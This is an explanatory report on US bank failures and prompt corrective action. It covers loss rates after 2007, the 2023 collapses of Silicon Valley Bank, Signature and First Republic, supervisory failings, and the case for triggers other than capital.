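Balla and colleagues explain the high losses by comparing the extra capital banks had at closure with the shortfall in their assets. A quarter before failure, the average bank reported capital of minus 2.0 percent of assets in the first period and plus 1.4 percent in the second, so the tiers had made regulators close banks with about 3.4 percentage points more capital. But in a crisis a failed bank's assets are typically worth only 75 to 85 percent of their book value, and the extra capital would cover less than a quarter of that shortfall. If assets fetch 80 percent of book value, regulators would have to close a bank while it still reported capital of 20 percent to avoid any loss, ten times the threshold in section 38.

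In both periods, banks that reported more interest earned but not yet received were more likely to fail, and their failures cost the FDIC more. A bank that keeps recording interest on a loan after the borrower has stopped paying can hide the bad loan and overstate its capital.

The insurance fund may also have paid a larger share of the losses in the second crisis. In 2008 Congress raised the insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000 per depositor, and the FDIC temporarily covered some business accounts in full, which left few uninsured depositors to share the losses. A higher loss to the fund therefore doesn't necessarily mean the failed banks were in worse condition.

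In the sample, 774 of 12,556 banks failed in the first period and 300 of 6,532 in the second. Multiplying each period's failure rate by the average loss per failure gives a rough expected loss to the fund of about 1.3 percent of a typical bank's assets in the first period and 1.2 percent in the second. The expected loss was therefore about the same, even though the second period had a much deeper recession and small banks had taken on far more construction lending before it. This is fairly good evidence that the reforms of the early 1990s helped, but the gain came from banks entering the crisis with more capital, not from smaller losses per failure.

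## Why did large banks fail in 2023 without reaching a trigger?

Most of the banks that failed after 2007 had made bad loans. The three large banks that failed in the spring of 2023 did so after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, Signature Bank on March 12 and First Republic Bank on May 1. All three had reported enough capital for the top tier, so section 38 had not required regulators to act based on their capital ratios.

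### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life-science companies, many of them start-ups that relied on venture capital. When venture capital investors invested heavily in 2020 and 2021, the start-ups deposited the money at the bank. Its parent company, SVB Financial Group, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure.

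A company that has just raised $20 million keeps far more than the insured $250,000 in its account. At the end of 2022, about 94 percent of the group's deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 percent at other large banks.

The bank put much of the new money into long-term government bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. Securities made up 55 percent of the group's assets, more than twice the share at its peers. Such securities carry almost no risk of default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that costs $100 and pays $1.50 a year is worth only about $80 once new ten-year bonds pay 4 percent. The owner still gets $100 back at maturity, but anyone who needs the cash sooner takes the loss.

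Accounting rules let a bank treat such a loss in two ways. The bank reports securities that it labels "available for sale" at market value on its balance sheet. It reports those that it labels "held to maturity" at roughly what it paid, because it has declared that it intends and is able to keep them. If it sells some of these early, it generally has to mark all of them down to market value. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent had $91.3 billion of held-to-maturity securities, earning an average of 1.7 percent a year. A rise of one percentage point in interest rates would reduce their market value by about 6 percent.

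Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and venture capital investment fell in the second half of the year. The start-ups kept spending but raised less new money. Deposits fell from $189 billion to $173 billion over the year, and the portion that earned no interest fell from $126 billion to $81 billion. The bank filled the gap partly with short-term borrowing, which rose from almost nothing to $13.6 billion, at an average rate of 4.4 percent.

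Silicon Valley Bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, its managers responded to a breach by changing the model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay. That year they also removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose, because the hedges reduced short-term profits.

On March 8, 2023, the parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of its available-for-sale securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The same day, Silvergate, a smaller bank with many cryptocurrency clients, announced that it would close. Depositors took the sale as a sign of distress, and venture capital investors and their companies quickly spread the alarm.

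Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on March 9, and its managers expected to lose over $100 billion more on March 10. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review puts the combined actual and expected withdrawals at roughly 85 percent of the bank's deposits. The bank did not have enough cash or collateral to cover them. At the end of 2022 it had pledged only $5.3 billion of securities at the discount window, the Federal Reserve's lending facility for banks, and it had not tested its ability to borrow there that year. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

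### Capital with and without the losses

Section 38 applies to a bank and not to its parent, so the calculation below uses Silicon Valley Bank's own capital at the end of 2022. Unrealized losses on held-to-maturity and available-for-sale securities did not reduce that capital. No bank has to deduct losses on held-to-maturity securities from its regulatory capital. Regulators once planned to make every bank deduct losses on available-for-sale securities, but banks complained that their capital would swing too much. As the Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 1* explains, the final rule covered only the largest and most international banks and let the rest opt out permanently, which Silicon Valley Bank did.

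| $ billions, then percent | As reported | After available-for-sale losses | After held-to-maturity losses too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common equity Tier 1 (and Tier 1) capital | 17.0 | 15.1 | about 0 |
| Total capital | 17.9 | 16.0 | 0.8 |
| Total capital to risk-weighted assets | 16.0% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Common equity Tier 1 to risk-weighted assets | 15.3% | 13.6% | about 0 |
| Leverage ratio | 8.0% | 7.1% | about 0 |
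| Tier | Well capitalized | Well capitalized | Critically undercapitalized |

The middle column deducts $1.9 billion, the after-tax loss on available-for-sale securities that the bank left out of its capital. The last column also deducts the loss of about $15.2 billion on held-to-maturity securities, which GAO put at 89 percent of the bank's common equity Tier 1 capital. With both losses deducted, the bank had essentially no equity and was well below the 2 percent threshold for the bottom tier.

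This calculation leaves risk-weighted and average assets at their reported values, which hardly matters when capital is close to zero. It also ignores the tax that the bank would have saved by selling held-to-maturity securities at a loss. If that saving were about 26 percent of the loss, as it was for the other securities, the bank would have kept about $3.9 billion of capital, or 1.9 percent of its assets, which is still just inside the bottom tier. Capital rules limit how much of a future tax saving a bank can count.

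A bigger assumption is that the bank would have had to sell its bonds at year-end prices. The calculation revalues the securities but not the deposits. When market rates reach 4 percent, $81 billion of deposits that pay no interest save a bank about $3.2 billion a year compared with borrowing the money. That saving can make up for much of the loss on the bonds if the depositors stay for years, but it is worth nothing if they leave next week. The last column therefore describes a bank about to face a run better than one whose depositors will stay.

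Even if the year-end report had counted every loss, regulators might not have closed the bank in time. The bank would have had notice of its tier on January 30, 2023, when the year-end Call Report was due, and regulators would have had 90 days, until April 30, to close it. The run began before that deadline, on March 9. But the losses had been growing through 2022, so earlier reports that counted them would probably have put the bank in a lower tier months before.

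The losses were public, since banks must disclose the market value of held-to-maturity securities in their accounts. In June 2022, an internal Federal Reserve report listed the bank among those with the highest unrealized losses relative to core capital, according to *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review. On March 1, 2023, 23 of the 24 stock analysts who covered the parent still advised investors to buy or hold its shares.

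### What the supervisors knew

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) compares the banks' strong capital with years of warnings from their examiners. At the end of 2022, the common equity Tier 1 ratio was about 12 percent at Silicon Valley Bank's parent and 10 percent at Signature. The parent's ratio was above average for banks of similar size.

Examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, noted in 2018 that the bank's funding was concentrated and could become volatile at short notice, but they kept giving its liquidity the best rating. The table shows the CAMELS ratings that GAO obtained for both banks (1 is best).

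| Year | Silicon Valley Bank, overall | Silicon Valley Bank, liquidity | Signature, overall | Signature, liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2020 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2021 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2022 | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| March 11, 2023 | – | – | 5 | 5 |

Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank intensified only after the bank grew into the Federal Reserve's program for large banks in 2021. The supervisory team expanded from about 8 people to 20. In their first liquidity review, the supervisors found "foundational shortcomings" in the bank's stress tests and emergency funding plans, and in November 2021 they issued six formal findings. But other examiners had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and the new team wondered whether it could reasonably change the rating so soon.

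Supervisors finally downgraded the bank on June 30, 2022, according to GAO. The Federal Reserve dates the downgrade to August, when it sent the bank a letter about its ratings. Supervisors also told the bank in August that they would prepare a memorandum of understanding, an informal and nonpublic agreement to correct its problems. They were still working on it when the bank failed in March 2023. By then the bank had 31 open findings on safety and soundness, about three times as many as its peers.

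Supervisors had also let a clear breach pass. From July 2022, a Federal Reserve regulation required the bank to hold enough liquid assets to pass its own stress test. The bank failed the test repeatedly, and its managers responded partly by making the test's assumptions less conservative. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that the shortfall violated the regulation and that supervisors should have demanded immediate action. At the time, supervisors called it an "operational" problem.

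Signature, a New York bank, had grown almost as recklessly. Its assets more than doubled between 2018 and 2021, and at the end of 2021 its uninsured deposits equaled 82 percent of its assets. Many of these deposits came from cryptocurrency businesses, which withdrew $12 billion in 2022. The bank covered withdrawals largely with its cash, which fell from $30 billion to $6 billion that year. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, Signature's depositors ran too, and its managers struggled to work out how much they needed to borrow.

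The FDIC, Signature Bank's federal supervisor, had criticized the bank's liquidity planning since 2018 and made 18 recommendations on liquidity in 2019. Some of the 2018 recommendations were still open when the bank failed. FDIC staff told GAO that the bank's managers sometimes reported a problem as fixed when it was not. Even so, the FDIC kept the bank's overall rating at 2 until March 11, 2023, when it cut the rating to 5 and told the bank it intended to take formal enforcement action. New York's regulator closed Signature the next day.

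Both supervisors could have used subsection (g) to treat a badly rated bank as if it were one capital tier lower. Signature's liquidity rating was poor enough to allow this from 2019, and Silicon Valley Bank's management rating was from mid-2022. The FDIC's inspector general found that Signature was still well capitalized before it failed. A downgrade would probably have changed little, because it would have limited the banks' use of brokered deposits and the interest rates they could offer, whereas their main weakness was large accounts held by ordinary business customers.

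### First Republic's seven weeks

First Republic failed more slowly. It lent to wealthy households, mostly through large mortgages at low fixed rates, and relied on uninsured deposits from those households and from businesses. Its customers began to withdraw money as Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. On March 16, eleven large banks deposited $30 billion to show their confidence in it. Deposits still fell from $176 billion at the end of 2022 to about $104 billion at the end of March. The March total included the $30 billion, so other depositors had withdrawn roughly $100 billion.

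First Republic replaced the withdrawn deposits by borrowing at higher rates than many of its mortgages earned. When it published its first-quarter figures on April 24, the withdrawals resumed. California's regulator closed it a week later, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase, which took over all the deposits. First Republic had about $229 billion in assets, making it the second-largest bank failure in US history after Washington Mutual.

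First Republic reported enough capital for the top tier even at the end of March, three weeks after the run began. Most of its unrealized losses were on mortgages, which banks carry at cost unless borrowers seem unlikely to repay. A rule that counted every loss on securities would have missed most of these losses. The FDIC reviewed its own supervision later that year and concluded that stronger action on interest rate risk and funding would have made the bank more resilient. It added that the bank might have failed anyway, given the size and speed of the run.

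### The rescue of uninsured depositors and its cost

On March 12, the Treasury Secretary invoked the systemic risk exception for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, after the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve unanimously recommended it. The agencies argued that losses for uninsured depositors would probably cause more runs and damage the wider economy. The same day, the Federal Reserve created a program that offered banks loans of up to one year. By April 19, about $74 billion in these loans was outstanding.

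In late March 2023, the FDIC estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost the insurance fund $20 billion and Signature's would cost $2.5 billion. It attributed $19.2 billion of the $22.5 billion total to protecting uninsured depositors. A special charge on the industry would recover that part, leaving the fund with a lasting cost of about $3.3 billion under those estimates. The FDIC warned that the figures were likely to change. When it adopted the charge in November 2023, it put the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at about $16.3 billion, and it has revised that estimate since. First Republic's failure did not require the systemic risk exception, but the FDIC initially expected it to cost the fund another $13 billion.

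Early estimates put the loss at about 10 percent of assets at Silicon Valley Bank and 2 percent at Signature. Those rates are far below the 26 percent average for small banks that failed between 2007 and 2013, even though the deposit insurance fund also covered uninsured depositors in 2023. A government bond that has lost value because rates rose still has a ready buyer at a known price, which a half-finished housing development may not have. The 2023 failures were expensive mainly because the banks were so large.

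### Were weak rules to blame?

*How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors* (2025), by Greg Feldberg, Carey Mott and Jill Cetina, which Tarullo cites, blames the rules. This view rests largely on a 2018 law and the regulations that followed in 2019, which relaxed requirements for banks the size of Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve found that the older rules would have applied to the bank's parent company from 2020, because it had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure.

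Under the older capital rule, the parent would have had to count its losses on available-for-sale securities, which would have reduced its common equity Tier 1 ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1 to 10.4 percent. The bank would still have been in the top tier, as the middle column of the table above shows, so the older rule would not have triggered section 38 either. But the parent might have raised more money or bought fewer long-dated bonds if rising rates had visibly reduced its capital.

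A March 2026 proposal would bring back this treatment for most banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion in assets, phased in over five years. Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* describes the proposal as a direct response to the events of 2023. On its own, the proposal would not have lowered Silicon Valley Bank's tier either, because it leaves out losses on held-to-maturity securities. It would also give banks a reason to put more securities in that category.

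The evidence on liquidity is stronger. The older rules included a liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it would lose in 30 days of stress. The parent would have fallen short of the required 100 percent at every month-end from March 2022 to February 2023, so supervisors would have seen a clear breach a year before the run. Its ratio would have been 73 percent in September and 83 percent in February, when it would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets to comply.

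But meeting the requirement would not have let the bank survive the run. If the bank met 83 percent of the requirement and was $14 billion short, the full requirement was roughly $80 billion, and depositors tried to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. The requirement could have helped only by making the bank change its business earlier. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that the parent might instead have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the stricter rules.

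### Or weak supervision?

From July 2022, the bank repeatedly broke the liquidity rule that did apply to it, and supervisors didn't insist on an immediate remedy. They might have treated a low liquidity coverage ratio the same way, which weakens the case for putting most of the blame on the 2019 changes.

The official reviews put much of the blame on supervision. GAO found that under the Federal Reserve's procedures, examiners were to consider how many findings were open and how serious they were, but the procedures didn't specify how many should lead to enforcement. Examiners mostly told GAO that the procedures were clear, yet they still acted late. Since August 2023, the FDIC has required its examiners to consider enforcement when a serious problem remains uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. GAO thinks this requirement would have made examiners consider enforcement at Signature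 as early as 2019, though they might have decided against it. GAO again asked Congress to require action based on measures other than capital.

The Federal Reserve's review partly links weak supervision to the change in policy. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Scheduled hours of supervision at Silicon Valley Bank's parent fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020 while the company was growing rapidly, although the pandemic accounts for some of the decline. In 2021, supervisors also dropped a planned agreement with the bank on information technology because they thought policymakers would not support it.

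This explanation calls for some caution. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that staff wrote the review in under seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight. Michael Barr, who commissioned it, had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, and the policy it criticizes was mostly his predecessor's. The evidence of pressure to go easy on banks comes mainly from interviews with people whose own work was under review, because there was no written instruction. The FDIC was also just as slow with Signature, which changes inside the Federal Reserve can't explain.

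In *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, also says that the failure exposed critical flaws in supervision, but she draws a different lesson, that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks. GAO's figures give her some support. Of the 68 formal findings that examiners issued to Silicon Valley Bank from 2018 until it failed, only 15 concerned liquidity or risk management. In 2020 and 2021, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they mentioned them only as advice and did not issue a formal finding until November 2022.

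Timing also limits what a tougher supervisor could have achieved. By the time the bank was downgraded in mid-2022, rates had risen and much of the loss on its bonds had already occurred. A 2021 order to reduce interest rate risk could have prevented a large part of that loss, but by late 2022 an order could only have made the bank recognize it and raise new capital, which investors might still have been willing to supply.

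### Was the run too fast for any system?

Section 38 sets deadlines of weeks or months, but Silicon Valley Bank failed less than two days after its depositors began to run. The table uses figures from the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*.

| Bank | Start of run | Share of deposits insured | Share withdrawn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
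| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10% | 16 days |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4% | 19 days |
| Silvergate | Late 2022 | 11% | 52% | possibly 7 days or less |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 6% | 25% | 1 day |

Social media and mobile banking probably sped up the run, as many accounts emphasize, but Continental Illinois lost 30 percent of its deposits in ten days in 1984, when neither existed. It had little in common with Silicon Valley Bank except that most of its deposits were uninsured. Concentration also matters, because when a few customers hold much of the money, a small number of decisions can empty a bank, and each large depositor has reason to leave before the others. According to an FDIC study summarized in veridelisi's *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, the top depositors held 39 percent of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, 50 percent at First Republic and 62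 percent at Signature.

The speed of the run is a good argument against any system that waits for withdrawals to begin, but a weaker one against acting in stages, because the bank's weaknesses built up slowly. The bank tripled in size over two years and breached its own interest rate limits for five years. Its unrealized losses grew for about a year before the run, and its quarterly reports showed the share of uninsured deposits throughout. Regulators had time to apply increasingly strict measures, but the ratios that would have triggered them did not move.

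Of the three explanations, slow supervision has the best evidence, because two agencies recorded the dangers years in advance and neither acted forcefully. The 2019 changes probably made Silicon Valley Bank weaker, but it would still have been in the top tier under the old rules. The speed of the run mainly explains why nothing could be done in the last week.

The way the run started also raises a problem for section 38's main remedy, an order to raise capital. Silicon Valley Bank's parent announced on March 8 that it was trying to raise capital voluntarily, and the announcement set off the run. A bank that depends on uninsured deposits may be able to raise capital safely only before its depositors think it needs to.

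## Would triggers other than capital work better?

Silicon Valley Bank still reported high capital in the week it failed, and many smaller banks that failed after 2007 had looked well capitalized a year earlier. Since 1991, GAO has argued for noncapital triggers, which are measures other than capital that would oblige regulators to act. Some of these measures give earlier warning, but they would also flag many sound banks, and regulators have resisted making them binding.

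### Why capital is a late signal

A loan can go bad long before the loss reduces a bank's capital. Suppose a developer with a $10 million loan misses a payment due on February 1. The bank lists the loan as past due in its report for March 31, but its capital doesn't change. In early May the payment is 90 days late, and the bank normally has to stop recording interest it hasn't received. Its managers hope the developer will recover, so they set aside only $1 million for the loss in the June report. In the autumn an appraiser values the property at $6 million, and the bank sets aside another $3 million in its December report. The bank doesn't have notice that it has fallen to a lower capital tier until that report is due on January 30, almost a year after the missed payment.

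Much of this delay arises because the bank estimates its own losses. Its managers have an incentive to estimate low, since a large loss may drop the bank out of the top tier, as IndyMac's managers feared. Jones and King (1995) and Peek and Rosengren (1996) gave early warnings of this lag.

Capital can be a late signal even when the books are accurate. A bank that doubles its construction lending hasn't lost anything yet, so its capital is a poor guide to the losses it may suffer in the next recession.

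### What GAO's tests found

In June 2011 GAO tested whether other measures would have predicted the bank failures of the previous few years. It matched each failed bank with two similar surviving banks in the same state. It then estimated each bank's chance of failing within a year, based on an index of loan concentration and five financial ratios that researchers had used to predict failures in earlier crises.

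A bank that was average on every measure in early 2008 had an estimated 2.8 percent chance of failing. The table shows how that chance changes when one measure rises by a standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between a bank and the average.

| Measure that rises | Chance of failure within a year |
|---|---|
| Bad loans and repossessed property, as a share of assets | 7.8% |
| Loan concentration index | 3.7% |
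| Large certificates of deposit, as a share of liabilities | 3.1% |
| Securities, as a share of liabilities | 2.3% |
| Earnings, as a share of assets | 2.1% |
| Equity capital, as a share of assets | 0.1% |

Capital did well in this test, so the results support adding other measures to it rather than replacing it. But when GAO tried to predict failures two years ahead, the weight on capital in its model fell by more than three-quarters, while the weight on bad loans rose by about half. This is good evidence that capital is a lagging indicator, although the two-year forecasts were also much less accurate overall.

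The model did better than the capital tiers at identifying the 25 banks that failed without entering a lower tier. From early 2008 data, it estimated their average risk of failing within a year at about 20 percent, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks. Both figures would be lower across the whole industry, because GAO's sample contained an unusually large share of failing banks. GAO also judged the model on the same failures used to estimate it, which tends to make a forecast look more accurate than it is.

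*Failing Banks* (2024), by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, follows most US commercial banks from 1863, a much longer period than GAO studied. It finds that banks tend to show rising losses, weakening solvency and growing reliance on expensive funding before they fail, so simple figures from public accounts predict failure well. Runs were common before deposit insurance, but the banks that failed in them were mostly weak already. These findings make it less likely that GAO's results merely reflect one property crash.

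Even so, GAO's model might well have missed Silicon Valley Bank. At the end of 2022 the bank was profitable and had few bad loans. It held more than half of its assets in securities, which GAO's model treated as a sign of safety because a bank can sell them quickly. Its uninsured deposits were mostly in ordinary business accounts, but GAO measured unstable funding by large certificates of deposit.

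### How many false alarms?

Because bank failures are rare, a trigger can catch most failing banks even though most of the banks it flags are sound. Suppose 2.8 percent of 5,000 banks will fail within a year, and a trigger catches 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the sound banks. It would flag 112 failing banks and 486 sound ones.

| | Will fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 112 | 486 | 598 |
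| Not flagged | 28 | 4,374 | 4,402 |
| Total | 140 | 4,860 | 5,000 |

Only 112 of the 598 flagged banks will fail, or about one in five. Regulators could reduce the false alarms by setting a stricter threshold. If the trigger flagged 2 percent of sound banks and half of the failing ones, about two in five flagged banks would fail, but the trigger would miss 70 failures instead of 28.

Whether one in five is good enough depends on what regulators do with the flagged banks. Suppose an extra examination costs $200,000 and saves an average of $2 million at a bank that is going to fail. Examining all 598 flagged banks would cost about $120 million and save $224 million. But if early closure saved $20 million at each failing bank and destroyed $10 million of value at each sound one, closing them all would save $2.2 billion and destroy $4.9 billion.

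A trigger with this accuracy could justify measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as an extra examination, a written plan or perhaps a temporary limit on growth. It couldn't justify closing a bank or dismissing its managers. But the examination would produce new information. If examiners correctly confirmed 90 percent of the flagged banks that were failing and wrongly confirmed 10 percent of those that were sound, about 150 banks would remain under suspicion, two-thirds of them heading for failure. Regulators would then have much better grounds for costly measures. This assumes that examiners don't repeat the trigger's mistakes, which they might if they relied on the same figures.

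In calm years, a much smaller share of the banks a trigger flagged would go on to fail. If only 10 of the 5,000 banks were going to fail, the same trigger would catch 8 and wrongly flag 499. A fixed threshold for bad loans would probably do better, since fewer banks have many bad loans in good times. Still, a trigger that flags hundreds of sound banks would give the industry a strong case for weakening it in years when supervisors are already under pressure to relax.

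### Comparing the candidates

The table gives a rough judgment of six possible triggers, based on the failures since 2007 and GAO's evidence.

| Trigger | Warning it can give | Ease of manipulation | Risk of causing a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans | One to two years | Moderate | Moderate |
| Liquidity | Several months | High if the bank sets the assumptions | High |
| Loan concentration | Several years | Low | Low |
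| Rapid growth | Several years | Low | Low |
| Examiners' ratings | About a year, if examiners act in time | Low for banks | Low while ratings are secret |
| Market prices | From months to none | Low for banks, higher for traders | High |

A trigger based on bad loans has the most support. GAO surveyed 29 regulators, researchers and bankers, and 26 of the 28 who answered thought that a trigger based on asset quality would make the tiers more effective. Fifteen of the 29 worked for regulators, so most of the regulators must have agreed. A bank can postpone such a trigger by lending a struggling borrower the money for the next payment, as thrifts did in the 1980s. The trigger would also give no warning of a failure like Silicon Valley Bank's.

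A liquidity trigger would address that kind of failure directly, and 19 of the 29 favored one. Silicon Valley Bank's parent would have fallen short of the old liquidity requirement in the months before the run. But a bank can improve its stress test result by changing the assumptions, as Silicon Valley Bank did. Large depositors who learned that a bank had breached a liquidity limit would also have an obvious reason to withdraw their money.

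Loan concentration builds up slowly and is hard to hide. GAO's concentration index squares the percentage of a bank's loans in each sector and adds the results, so a bank that lends to only one sector scores 10,000. In early 2008, commercial real estate averaged 59 percent of loans at banks that later failed, compared with 39 percent at similar banks that survived. Calculated from each group's average loan shares, the index is about 4,100 for the failed banks and 2,800 for the survivors. The index still helped to predict failure after GAO accounted for the share of commercial real estate, so it may also help if the next crisis starts in another sector.

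Regulators tried in the 1990s to make capital requirements depend on concentration, but GAO reports that they couldn't find a reliable enough measure. The index shows why this is difficult, since it doesn't measure whether sectors tend to get into trouble together, and using it to set requirements would penalize a sound bank in a farming town for lending to farmers.

Rapid growth is even simpler to measure. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, while the median growth at 19 similar banks was 33 percent, according to GAO. Depositors are unlikely to see fast growth as a sign of distress. The natural response is to slow the growth until the bank's controls catch up, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Some well-run banks also grow quickly, so growth alone would be a poor reason for harsher action.

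Examiners' ratings contain information that the ratios lack. When GAO added the overall CAMELS rating to its model, the rating helped to predict failure. But ratings alone predicted failure much less well than the ratios did, and they often changed late. Among 292 failed banks, 65 percent skipped an overall rating of 3, usually by falling from 2 to 4 in one quarter. Examiners might also hesitate longer to give a poor rating if it automatically triggered sanctions.

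Market prices are available every day, but most small banks have no traded shares or bonds. Analysts' recommendations gave almost no warning about Silicon Valley Bank, although its bond losses were public. An automatic trigger could also change the prices it relies on. If investors expect regulators to restrict a bank once its share price falls below $20, they have reason to sell at $22, which may push the price below $20.

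Growth and concentration therefore look best suited to triggering mild early duties, and bad loans to triggering stronger ones. A combined score would be harder for a bank to manipulate than any single ratio, and GAO thought such a score could work. But a bank might find it harder to see what it had to fix, and a regulator could change the result by adjusting the weights.

### Changing the capital thresholds instead

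The option that scored highest in GAO's survey keeps capital as the trigger but makes the thresholds depend on a bank's risks. Suppose a bank has total capital of 9 percent of risk-weighted assets and lends almost entirely to property developers. Under current rules it counts as adequately capitalized, because the minimum is 8 percent. If regulators raised the minimum to 10 percent for banks with concentrated lending, the bank would be undercapitalized before it had lost anything.

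This approach would catch some risky banks earlier without a separate set of sanctions. It would still need a good measure of risk, which is hard to design, as the existing risk weights show. Raising every threshold came second. It would give banks a larger cushion, but it would also catch more sound banks and do little about shortages of cash. An industry group added that the tiers already make downturns worse, because they discourage banks from using their capital when they need it.

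### Section 39: standards without numbers

Congress tried to make regulators act on problems other than low capital when it passed section 39 alongside the capital tiers in 1991. The original version required regulators to set numerical standards for asset quality and earnings, so a bank with too many bad loans would have breached a limit. In 1994 Congress removed that requirement and let regulators issue the standards as guidelines instead of regulations. GAO concluded in 1996 that regulators had about as much discretion as they'd had before 1991.

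Under section 39, if a bank falls short of a standard, the regulator may ask for a plan to fix the problem but is not required to. It must issue an order only if it has asked for a plan and the bank then fails to submit an acceptable one or to carry it out. FDIC officials told GAO in 2024 that they had used section 39 to escalate a concern only three times since January 2018, and Federal Reserve officials said they had not used it that way.

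Since 2014 the OCC has had enforceable standards for how national banks with at least $50 billion in assets govern themselves and manage risk. Its examiners told GAO that the standards help because examiners can base escalation on a regulation. The Federal Reserve has only supervisory guidance on these subjects for the banks it supervises, and under its own rules since 2021, it won't take enforcement action over a "violation" of guidance. Its officials think their general power to act against unsafe or unsound practices is sufficient, but they had that power over Silicon Valley Bank, which failed before they had completed even an informal enforcement action.

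Discretion can also work well. GAO describes a community bank whose growing financial technology business worried the OCC. About three months after criticizing the bank's risk management, examiners began a special examination of that business. They found legal violations, took informal enforcement action and demanded a plan. When the bank broke the plan and kept growing, the OCC took formal action. Supporters of triggers want this kind of escalation, and here it happened without a numerical threshold requiring it. GAO also found no case in its OCC sample where examiners should have escalated a concern under the agency's own criteria but didn't. The sample was too small and selective to show how often discretion works this well.

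### Section 166: the rule that never arrived

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the Federal Reserve a second chance to create early triggers. Section 166 requires it to write rules for early action at large bank holding companies and certain other financial firms. The rules must use forward-looking measures as well as capital. The deadline was January 2012, and the Federal Reserve proposed a rule that year with triggers that included market indicators, but never finalized it.

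Federal Reserve officials told GAO that other rules now achieve much of what the proposed section 166 rule was meant to do. For example, large firms face limits on payouts when their capital falls, and they must report liquidity shortfalls and submit plans to correct them. The officials acknowledged that some important parts of the proposal, including the market triggers, have not been put in place. Because section 166 covers holding companies, a finished rule would have complemented the tiers in section 38, which apply only to banks.

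### The regulators' objections

In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider new triggers. The regulators set up a working group and eventually decided not to ask Congress for any. Federal Reserve officials later told GAO that they had not carefully considered the advantages and disadvantages of new triggers. This makes the decision weaker evidence against them, but the regulators have also made several specific objections.

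The FDIC warned in 2011 that noncapital triggers carried a greater risk of unintended consequences. GAO answered that the basis for this concern was unclear and that the benefits mattered too. By 2024, FDIC officials accepted that triggers would help banks avoid the mistakes behind the recent failures and would cost little to introduce. But they said that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one, and they thought the public might see the triggers as restrictions on lending.

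The point about past crises is strong, because a trigger based on property loans would have helped in 2006 but not at Silicon Valley Bank. GAO's concentration index addresses part of the problem because it doesn't single out a sector, but it covers only loans. Using several triggers would catch more kinds of failure but would also cause more false alarms.

Federal Reserve officials also argued that precise criteria would leave examiners too little room to respond to new risks. GAO replied by citing a report from the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, which argued that rules can set a minimum while supervisors use their judgment to go further. GAO's argument is stronger, because Section 38 already works this way for capital and a minimum duty to act doesn't stop an examiner from acting sooner. The duty does take up examiners' time, however, and Tarullo's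 account of examiners working through lists of priorities suggests that this is a real problem.

The officials' objection to liquidity triggers is harder to answer. Banks hold liquid assets to use in an emergency. If a bank faces punishment when those assets fall below a limit, it may hoard them just when it should be paying depositors. The officials also feared that traders would push market prices towards a trigger if they knew what would follow. GAO responded that Congress had asked the Federal Reserve to balance these concerns against the need for early action, which is true but doesn't explain how. One way would be to make the first consequence a mandatory review, so that a bank could use its cash without immediate punishment.

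All of GAO's statistical evidence concerns prediction. GAO says that noncapital triggers would limit losses to the insurance fund, but nobody has observed how banks and regulators would behave under them. Banks would try to stay within each limit, which might make them safer or might only make the measure less informative. The 2023 failures are decent evidence that binding triggers would have led to earlier action, since supervisors had already documented the problems, but it is less certain that earlier action would have saved the banks.

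A review for the FDIC's inspector general concluded that First Republic's failure might warrant noncapital triggers, according to American Banker's *FDIC OIG report identifies areas for improvement in First Republic Bank's oversight*.

### Where reform stands in late 2026

In March 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring noncapital triggers, for instance by adding them to section 38. GAO reported that Congress had taken no action by February 2026. The Federal Reserve agreed in 2024 to write clearer criteria for when examiners should move from criticism to enforcement, but on August 7, 2026, its staff said they were still evaluating the procedures.

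Progress on the older laws has been similar. GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve finish the section 166 rule and decide whether to adopt governance standards under section 39, and it still lists those recommendations as open. The FDIC proposed such standards in October 2023 and later withdrew them. The FDIC did follow a more modest GAO recommendation by building systems to track all its supervisory recommendations, which should help it notice problems that banks leave unfixed.

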